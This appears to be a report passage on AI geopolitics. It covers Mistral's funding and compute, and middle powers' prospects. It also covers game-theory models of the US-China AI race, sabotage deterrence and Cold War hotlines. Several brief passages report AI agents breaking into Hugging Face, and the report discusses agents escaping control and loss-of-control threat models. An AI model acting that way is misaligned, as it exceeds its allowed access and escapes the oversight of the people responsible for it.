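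Mistral's best argument is cybersecurity, one of the areas where Mensch said Large 4 was ahead of the Chinese models. Large 4 scored 82 per cent on the CyberGym test, more than any rival, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about zero because they declined tasks. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that attempted them, scored 79 per cent and beat Large 4 on both other cyber tests in the same group.

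### Mistral's money and chips

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion, about $3.5 billion, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it Europe's largest equity round for a technology company. Mistral had also borrowed $830 million earlier in the year for a data centre outside Paris (*Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round*, The Straits Times, 2026), bringing the combined total to roughly $4.3 billion.

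Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, or $250 million a day. At that rate, it would spend everything Mistral raised in 2026 in a little over 17 days. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. That averages nearly $18 billion a year, about four times Mistral's total. The comparison with Alphabet slightly overstates the gap because Alphabet's spending also supports search and YouTube, but it also slightly understates it because Mistral has to pay its staff out of the money it raised.

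Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators, according to t3n. Each performs somewhat more than twice as many operations per second as an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to about 9,000 H100s. Huawei's Horinger data centre has nine times as much computing power, and Colossus 2 has more than a hundred times as much.

Yet 3,800 Blackwell chips are enough to train a good model. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which these chips could perform in about three weeks at 40 per cent of their peak speed. *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* (Kobie, 2026) reports Mensch's claim that the new funding gives Mistral computing power "very comparable" to that of Chinese laboratories. The claim is believable for a start-up such as Moonshot, but not for Alibaba.

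Mistral seems to lag the Americans because it lacks money, and therefore chips. Its disadvantage against the Chinese start-ups is harder to identify. It may lack spare computing power for failed experiments, experience in the later stages of training, or engineers who have already built several models of this size. Large 4 is only the next step up from Mistral's previous large model, from December 2025, which had 675 billion parameters and was trained on 3,000 H200s, according to Mistral AI.

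Mistral may not close the gap in chips either. The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation* reports that Mensch expects the computing capacity Mistral owns to roughly double over five years, and that Mistral will rent some of its capacity to others. By comparison, the Horinger site quadrupled in 14 months. A doubling seems slow for a company that has also committed €1.2 billion to a data centre in Sweden, so the figure may understate Mistral's plans. Mistral expects more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue this year, but that would cover less than a fifth of the cost of a site like Horinger.

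### Britain, South Korea and the Gulf

Britain has the researchers but lacks British-controlled capital on a scale that could keep a company like DeepMind independent. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the Gemini models it develops there and in California are among the world's best. Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking of Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, in the week of 16 to 22 November, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). All of the top ten were American, counting Gemini. It should count as American because Google bought DeepMind in 2014, pays for its work and supplies its chips, and Alphabet decides when a model comes out. Isambard-AI, the British government's main AI supercomputer, has about 5,400 chips roughly equal to H100s, fewer than Mistral used when measured in H100 equivalents.

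South Korea has chip factories, large technology companies and a government that wants a national model. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to develop candidates, planned to eliminate some at each review until two remained, and set a target of 95 per cent of the performance of the leading foreign models. The budget, divided among the teams, was about 530 billion won ($390 million), or about a ninth of Mistral's September round.

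The first review, in January 2026, showed how hard it is to build a national model cheaply. The ministry dropped Naver, the country's largest search company, partly because its model used an image-reading component from Alibaba's Qwen. Reusing open components is one of the quickest ways to catch up, but a programme meant to prove independence can hardly allow it. Nvidia has promised Korea more than 260,000 chips, which would be plenty for a frontier training run. However, they are to be split among the government and four corporate groups, and many will be used to run factories and design cars. Korea lacks a single developer with most of the country's chips and enough customers to pay for the next model.

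The Gulf states have money, land and energy. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Either allotment would have roughly the computing power of Horinger and about nine times that of Mistral's training cluster. Both countries have their own developers, but Artificial Analysis still ranked Mistral's model above theirs in October. This comparison is early, since the chips may not have been running for long, but it suggests that the Gulf mainly lacks experienced researchers. The first large block of the planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi is for OpenAI, which will bring its own models. The chips also come with American conditions that limit whom the hosts can serve.

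### Why the chip suppliers have no frontier developer

Three places outside the United States and China control steps that every frontier model depends on. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced kind. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture almost all leading AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. None of the three places has used this position to develop a frontier model.

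Part of the explanation is that the Netherlands doesn't gain computing power from being home to ASML. ASML sells machines to TSMC, TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, and Nvidia sells them to whichever cloud company has ordered the most. A Dutch developer has to wait for Nvidia's chips like any other buyer, and has less money to spend on them than Microsoft.

The suppliers also have good commercial reasons not to build their own models. TSMC built its business on a promise not to compete with its customers, who hand it their most secret designs. A TSMC model that threatened Google's would put Google's chip orders at risk. TSMC also needs its money to stay ahead in manufacturing, and it spent about $41 billion on capital equipment in 2025. Chipmaking skills, such as stacking memory chips, are little help in teaching a model to write software. Google and Huawei do combine chips and models, but each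 started with a huge software business or a state-backed home market.

ASML and Samsung have instead bought shares in Mistral. ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025, about 4 per cent of ASML's sales that year, for an 11 per cent stake, and Samsung led Mistral's 2026 funding round. According to The Paypers, both also want to use Mistral's technology in their own production. This is a sensible hedge for a manufacturer, because it gets useful software and a share of the profits without having to fund a frontier laboratory alone.

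A country that controls a bottleneck can refuse to supply others, but in practice Washington has directed much of that power. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, would not license the export. The United States also has a legal hold over the machines because they contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection. For the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea, refusing to supply American companies would be far more dangerous than refusing Chinese ones, and it would immediately hurt their own exports.

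### Could a third contender still emerge?

For many users, open-weight models make it less important whether only two countries can compete. A hospital in Lyon can run a capable model on its own machines, whoever trained it. Mistral itself offers customers Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis. Mensch says this creates no serious dependency because the data stays on Mistral's systems. He also argues that relying on Chinese models is risky in the long run, because nobody outside China knows when the next version will come or whether Beijing will restrict exports. Both points are reasonable, though Mistral has an interest in the second because it sells a European alternative. Downloaded weights cannot be taken back, but they soon become outdated. In late October, the best released weights were 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

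Cheaper training should help newcomers more, and up to a point it does. Switzerland is a good test. heise online's *Mistral 3* mentions Apertus, a language model that ETH Zurich and other Swiss institutions built. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

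That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, which performed nearly as well as GPT-5. Apertus performs far below that level. Its developers had other aims, including full openness and respect for website owners who did not want their text used, and these limited their data. Even so, Apertus shows that a public institution can have enough computing power and still lack much of what makes a model good. The leaders can also adopt more efficient methods and apply them to a hundred times as many chips.

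Several states could address the shortage of money by pooling their funds. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and estimated that it would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The upper estimate is nearly $14 billion a year, somewhat less than Alibaba's average and about a seventh of what Alphabet spent in 2025. With that budget, a pooled laboratory might join the Chinese developers a few months behind the frontier, but it would need far more money to lead.

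The main argument for a joint laboratory is that it would insure its members against losing access to foreign models. In the summer of 2026, as The Straits Times notes, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its most advanced models. A country with a decent model of its own has less to fear from such an order. Supporters also expect a joint laboratory to attract researchers who now leave for California. Sceptics of national models, among them Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, think middle powers would do better to secure access to foreign models and build strength in the parts of the AI economy where they already have an advantage. They could then spend the money on using AI well, which may matter more for growth than owning a model that is half a year old. Leicht's approach depends on foreign suppliers keeping their word, which the summer's order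 put in doubt.

Governments also tend to divide up large projects. The European Commission plans up to five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. One site with Blackwell chips would have nearly three times Horinger's computing power. Five sites under different owners would satisfy more member states but would not necessarily give any single developer enough computing power to train at the frontier.

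Mistral's September round is a small-scale pooled effort. A Korean company led the round, with the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose backers include the European Commission, as co-lead, and ASML took part. The chips will come from Nvidia, so the US government will still have some control over what Mistral can build. In a larger alliance, the Netherlands and South Korea could try to change that by jointly offering steady supplies of chipmaking machines and memory in return for guaranteed chips and access to models. Such a deal seems more achievable than overtaking OpenAI. If an alliance did reach the frontier, however, any agreement to slow down would need a third party's consent, whereas today the US and Chinese governments have authority over nearly every developer that the agreement would have to bind.

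## Why neither side wants to slow down first

An agreement to slow AI development would mainly have to bind developers in two countries, so game theorists can start with a two-player model. Each player chooses to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The sensible choice depends on how a player ranks the four possible outcomes, and much of the disagreement over AI policy is about that ranking.

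### Two games with different answers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, presents a simple model of two countries competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If both race or both are cautious, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. Racing by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by c, because hurried development makes misuse, loss of control and war more likely.

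For example, suppose A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1. If both countries hold back, each can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A country that races alone can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7, which leaves its rival with 3. If both race, each can expect 6 − 1 = 5. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| c = 1 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
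| **US races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (7 instead of 6) or races (5 instead of 3). China can reason the same way, so both race and get 5, although both would have preferred the 6 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects, questioned separately, who each do better by betraying the other.

Now raise the shared cost of racing to 3 and leave everything else alone.

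| c = 3 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing is still the better response to a rival that races (a payoff of 3 against 1), but holding back is now the better response to a rival that holds back (6 against 5). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but will each go after a hare alone if they doubt that the others will stay at their posts. Abraham and colleagues' general rule is that the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, and a stag hunt when it is smaller. Here, (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 2.

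A stag hunt still requires trust. With these numbers, a government should hold back only if it believes the chance of its rival doing the same is above 2/c. This threshold is 67 per cent when c is 3 and 40 per cent when c is 5.

In both tables, a country whose rival is racing gains 2 points by racing too. No value of c changes this, because the rival has already imposed that cost on everyone. So a serious incident could persuade a government that AI is far more dangerous than it had thought, and give it a reason to seek an agreement but not to stop first. This assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two hurried projects are riskier than one, a country gains some safety by dropping out, even if its rival keeps racing.

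Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, relax that assumption and still find that pausing alone is much harder to justify than pausing together. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost everything.) A state that "pauses" in their model takes full precautions and can still win, only more slowly, while a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They express the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what the technology requires, a mutual pause is stable in the model once that multiple reaches about 1.6. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only above about 8.9. A government that put the multiple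 at five would therefore join a mutual pause but would not pause first.

Two sides in a prisoner's dilemma can often cooperate if they play repeatedly, because each can punish cheating in the next round. AGI weakens this incentive because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if, until it does, both sides do better under mutual caution than under mutual racing. A government that expects AGI in two years therefore has much less reason to be patient than one that expects it in twenty.

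Inspection can also help, even if it misses most cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. A country caught cheating in time gets only the open-race payoff of 1.0. If inspectors catch 32 per cent of cheating in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than mutual restraint. This deterrent is limited, though, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

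Computing power also keeps growing during a pause, so a side that cheats needs less and less time to catch up. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause but under six months two years later, so inspectors would have to work faster to be useful. After about 19 months, the necessary inspection costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of inspection extends that limit to almost 32 months. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for several of these values, so the dates matter less than the finding that a pause becomes harder to police as it goes on.

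### Trading safety for speed

Governments and companies usually have options between full speed and a complete stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a rival, where e stands for enmity, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when e = 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

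Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the follower has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader then succeeds with probability s, so the follower expects (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Since that is also its chance of success, it expects almost s − Δ.

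Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without making overtaking worthwhile, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or higher. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula with a short verbal argument.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. The follower then gains nothing by overtaking, because its expected payoff is 0.3 whether it accepts defeat (0.6 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.5 − 0.2). Increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 while enmity stayed at 1 would raise safety by the same amount. An American official who thinks a Chinese victory would mean enslavement has an enmity close to 1.

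### What the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues' oddest result is that teams behave more safely when they know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, talent matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
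| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it or its rival stands expects a small cut in safety to decide the race only rarely, so the extra danger is often not worth it. When two teams know they are almost level, a small cut does decide the race, so the leader has to make it too. In both columns, the race is safest when teams know neither position. In the second column, where enmity is lower and corner-cutting matters more, it is safer for teams to know both positions than for each to know only its own.

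Hiding progress could make it harder for Washington and Beijing to sustain restraint. Armstrong and colleagues' model does not capture this effect because its teams choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good, becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can last in between. Restraint becomes harder to sustain when the firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

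The two findings are compatible because they concern different information. Learning that a rival is close behind tempts the leading country to hurry, while learning quickly that a rival has kept its promise makes it safer for a country to keep its own. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the two countries tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are. Sharing locations would help inspectors without revealing exactly who is ahead. Reports on capabilities would reveal both whether a country has kept its promise and who is ahead, and they are harder to check.

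### Can a lead be spent on safety?

One argument for staying well ahead of China is that a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful. Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports this. When enmity is 1, a leader whose lead grows from 0.2 to 0.6 can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.6. But how a country gets its lead also matters. If chip controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but the resentment they caused raised enmity from 0.4 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

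On most estimates, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. Gan considers a leader that is six months ahead and stops completely while the follower continues at full speed. He assumes the follower would need 12 months to catch up, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. From this, Gan infers that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. The follower slows as it gets closer because it has fewer of the leader's ideas left to copy. If Chinese developers rely more on their own research than this, the lead would run out sooner. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is an argument for the chip controls.

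In the same scenario, a one-year pause by the leader alone reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 per cent, almost as much as a one-year mutual pause, which reduces it to 27 per cent. But the leader has then used up its entire lead, while the two countries could extend a mutual pause. The value of extending it to two years depends almost entirely on what the first country to finish could do about the other's project. The risk is 7 per cent if that country can end the danger for everyone, for example by a defensive intervention, and 79 per cent if the other project carries on.

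Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a lead also makes the leader more willing than the follower to take precautions. If one state has a lead of 0.2 and their other assumptions are unchanged, it will take full precautions even against a racer if it considers a catastrophe more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower will do so only above 3.6, even if the leader is already being careful. Between those values, the leader slows down and the follower keeps racing. A big enough lead can therefore make it rational for the leader to slow down first, but it gives the follower no reason to do the same.

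*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that players also responded to what their opponent had just done. The players were volunteers in a laboratory game, but ministers and chief executives face much the same temptation. An American lead could make Chinese developers less careful, even if it makes American developers more careful.

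In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a follower's recklessness does no damage. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though no one had won the race. A follower's agents could do the same.

### Two states, many companies

An even bigger problem is that American companies are competing with each other as well as with China. On Epoch AI's index in spring 2026, OpenAI's best model was 7.8 points ahead of the one from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, but only 2.8 ahead of Google's. If OpenAI gave up 7.8 points to work on safety, Google would overtake it long before Moonshot did, so the smaller gap governs OpenAI's behaviour. The same is true in China, where several developers are within a few points of each other.

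Adding competitors, by itself, also lowers safety. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose a level of 1 (complete safety), four choose 0.5 and eight choose 0.25.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models competition inside one country. In the model, three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes the race takes 18 months at full speed. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September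 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan predicts it will not slow the race.

A government that slowed all its companies at once would still face foreign rivals. In Gan's two-country paper, some domestic rules make the leading country's own AI safer but increase the danger to the world. These rules slow the leader late in the process, which lets a racing follower catch up when both have very powerful systems. This is probably the most serious form of American officials' argument against regulation. But it applies only to particular rules, and it assumes that the follower will not slow down whatever the leader does.

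States also differ from the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model in how they make decisions. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also has to compete with the other party every four years, and may choose short-term policies that harm the country's long-term position. They add that a country that comes second may keep developing AI and cause its own disaster later. The usual argument for racing, "if we don't build it, they will", obscures these differences. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, observes that "they" can mean DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. A company can make this argument about a domestic rival and a senator can make it about China, but only the companies share a government that could stop both sides.

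### The case for a stag hunt

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against treating the race for superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma. It starts from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. If so, the paper argues, a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A state that lost control of the system would face something stronger than its own army. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

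If this is right, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the game is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs, in the order their argument requires, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will.

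Another example in the same paper leads to a very different conclusion. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Building is the safer choice, and the United States would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back before it stopped. The example leaves out the risks of war and of a takeover at home, and it assumes that victory is close. An official who accepts those omissions will find the call for trust naive.

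Katzke and Futerman think verification could be good enough, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and would look different from civilian AI. It is doubtful that the project would look different, because companies train commercial frontier models in the same data centres, and an inspector could find it hard to tell when commercial work had become a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman concede that cheaper training would make control harder, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 shows how cheap a good model has become.

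*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. Because the formula has no term for disaster, a prisoner's dilemma is almost inevitable. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, assume grave dangers in every outcome where at least one state races. Neither ranking of outcomes is based on evidence about what leaders in Washington or Beijing want. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) extends a series of game models to include risks that build up over time, and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

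A country can also change the game by making second place less damaging. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this amounts to raising B, the value of second place. If second place is worth 7 to both countries instead of 2, then (0.5 − 0.25)(10 − 7) is 0.75, and even the mild danger of c = 1 is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The United States could start without China's agreement, but it would change only its own payoffs.

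### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of sabotage could restrain both sides even if they don't trust each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). A state that sees a rival approaching dominance, or about to lose control of its AI, can sabotage the rival's project. If both sides know this, neither has much reason to start racing. In the first table above, racing alone is worth only one point more than mutual restraint, so an expected loss of more than one point from sabotage would deter it.

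The sabotage could come in stages. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, tampering with models and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These precedents are only partly encouraging, because North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway and none of the three countries could have retaliated as China could.

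Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have been accused of warmongering. They reply that they are analysing a dynamic that may soon exist, as Cold War strategists did, and are not calling for attacks. Their reply is partly fair, and MAIM has the advantage of needing no treaty. But they also propose ways to make the threat more reliable, so critics can reasonably ask whether it would work.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on how well each side can see what the other is doing. A missile attack, which MAD deters, is unmistakable, but MAIM is supposed to deter a research project whose progress outsiders can barely measure. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the threat is stable only if each side has a good enough view of the other's work and the means to sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that covert sabotage might stop working.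 Deterrence would then rest on threats to fire missiles at data centres, which they consider unstable. A leader might not believe such a threat, or might believe it and strike first.

A MAIM standoff would also make accidents more dangerous. Both governments would expect cyberattacks on their data centres, so either could mistake an intrusion by escaped agents for the start of a sabotage campaign and retaliate.

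The threat also helps the country that is behind more than the one that is ahead. The United States has more to lose from a rule against getting too far ahead, and American officials who believe they are winning have little reason to accept it.

### Whether there is a race at all

All these models assume that there is a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has argued that the race is partly a story told by people who benefit from it. The obvious candidates are companies that want lighter regulation or public money, and officials who want bigger budgets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites him, similarly argues that China is not publicly acting as if it were racing to superintelligence, and that some Americans may be exaggerating the threat.

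People who benefit from saying there is a race may still be right, and saying it can help bring one about. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. According to Katzke and Futerman, the idea had not yet had much influence on American policy, but a cautious official in Beijing could hardly ignore it. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both sides can end up racing even if only one believes it is in a race. If Washington thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and Beijing thinks it is in a stag hunt, Washington races, and Beijing's best reply is to race as well.

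Public evidence suggests that Beijing's priority is wide economic use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a policy that combines control with diffusion, in which companies offering AI to the Chinese public have duties on content, data, labelling and incident handling, while the government promotes Chinese AI abroad. The chair's statement at the World AI Conference in July 2026 endorsed open-source development and recorded an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would probably not encourage its best developers to release their models openly.

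Chinese buyers have ordered few H200 chips. If Bessent is right that this is because China wants to be self-reliant, it also suggests that China is not sprinting to the frontier, since it is willing to lose time there. Renting chips abroad may have kept the delay short, however.

Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the roadmap to argue against an American moratorium. The sum matches Alibaba's February 2025 pledge, which also covers ordinary cloud computing, and a company's ambition is not the same as a state's. Beijing could still adopt the goal of superintelligence later, and a successful economic policy would give it more engineers, chips and money to pursue that goal.

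Public documents would probably not reveal a secret project. The Chinese rules on AI services don't cover research or internal use, so a laboratory that released nothing would have little to report under them. China's chip shortage also makes its intentions hard to infer, because a government that lacked the chips to race would look much like one that did not want to. A huge cluster that the state reserved for a single developer would be better evidence of a sprint, and the building would probably be visible in satellite images. Huawei's Horinger site is far too small to be such a cluster.

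## Earlier hotlines and talks between rivals, 1963 to 2024

Rivals that refuse to slow down can still agree to warn each other when something goes wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union did so during the nuclear arms race, and the United States and China have tried several times since 1998. Some of these arrangements worked under pressure, while others failed the first time they were needed. They are the best available evidence of how well the AI incident channel agreed in 2026 might work.

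### Washington and Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 prompted the first hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war while exchanging messages that took hours to arrive. That December, American negotiators proposed a direct link for emergencies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, they meant military crises moving too fast for ordinary consultation. They saw no need to list in advance every situation in which a leader might use the link.

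The U.S. and Soviet governments' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) requires each government to keep its end of the link working and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government. It does not require either government to send a warning or reply to one. Most of the text concerns equipment, including four sets of teleprinters for each capital and a year's supply of spare parts. Washington writes in English and Moscow in Russian, so each side translates the messages it receives.

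The first hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union was a text link, not a red telephone, and its American end was in the Pentagon, as the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains. The two countries decided against voice because leaders would have depended on hurried interpreters, whereas they could read a written message carefully before answering. Operators tested the link every day from August 1963. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, the two sides used it almost two dozen times, including to explain American fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have taken for preparations to join the war. President Nixon used it in 1971 and 1973. Neither government has published a full list of messages, so the successes may be better known than the failures.

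A separate agreement of 30 September 1971 obliged each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. The agreement is probably the closest Cold War precedent for a promise to report an AI system that has escaped control, though covering the AI incidents of 2026 would have required a far broader trigger.

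Incidents at sea were more frequent and less dramatic. On two consecutive days in 1967, American and Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan. The collisions caused only dents and broken guardrails. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010), a study for the US Naval War College, describes the political reaction. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted new guidance for American captains to include the possible use of weapons. The Soviet naval commander, Admiral Gorshkov, replied that it was not hard to imagine what would happen if ships started shooting whenever they collided.

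Washington proposed talks on naval incidents in 1968, and Moscow took more than two years to accept. The naval staffs then needed only two sessions of nine days each to reach an agreement. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to practical discussion and a lack of publicity. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to use accepted signals when they manoeuvred close to the other navy, and surveillance ships to keep a safe distance. It banned mock attacks and shining lights on the other side's bridge. After an incident, the navies exchanged information through the naval attachés in each capital, and they met every year to review the record.

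In 1985, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to FAS. Lehman was building up a fleet to fight the Soviet one, so he had little reason to overstate the benefits of an agreement with Moscow, though other changes since the 1960s could also explain the decline. A harder case came in 1988, when two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones that were sailing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. Both governments protested in public. Four months later, the admirals discussed the incident at their annual meeting with what Griffiths calls remarkable frankness, and their recommendations led to a political settlement within a year. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* reports that eleven other NATO members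 eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow.

### The 1998 maritime agreement and the EP-3 collision

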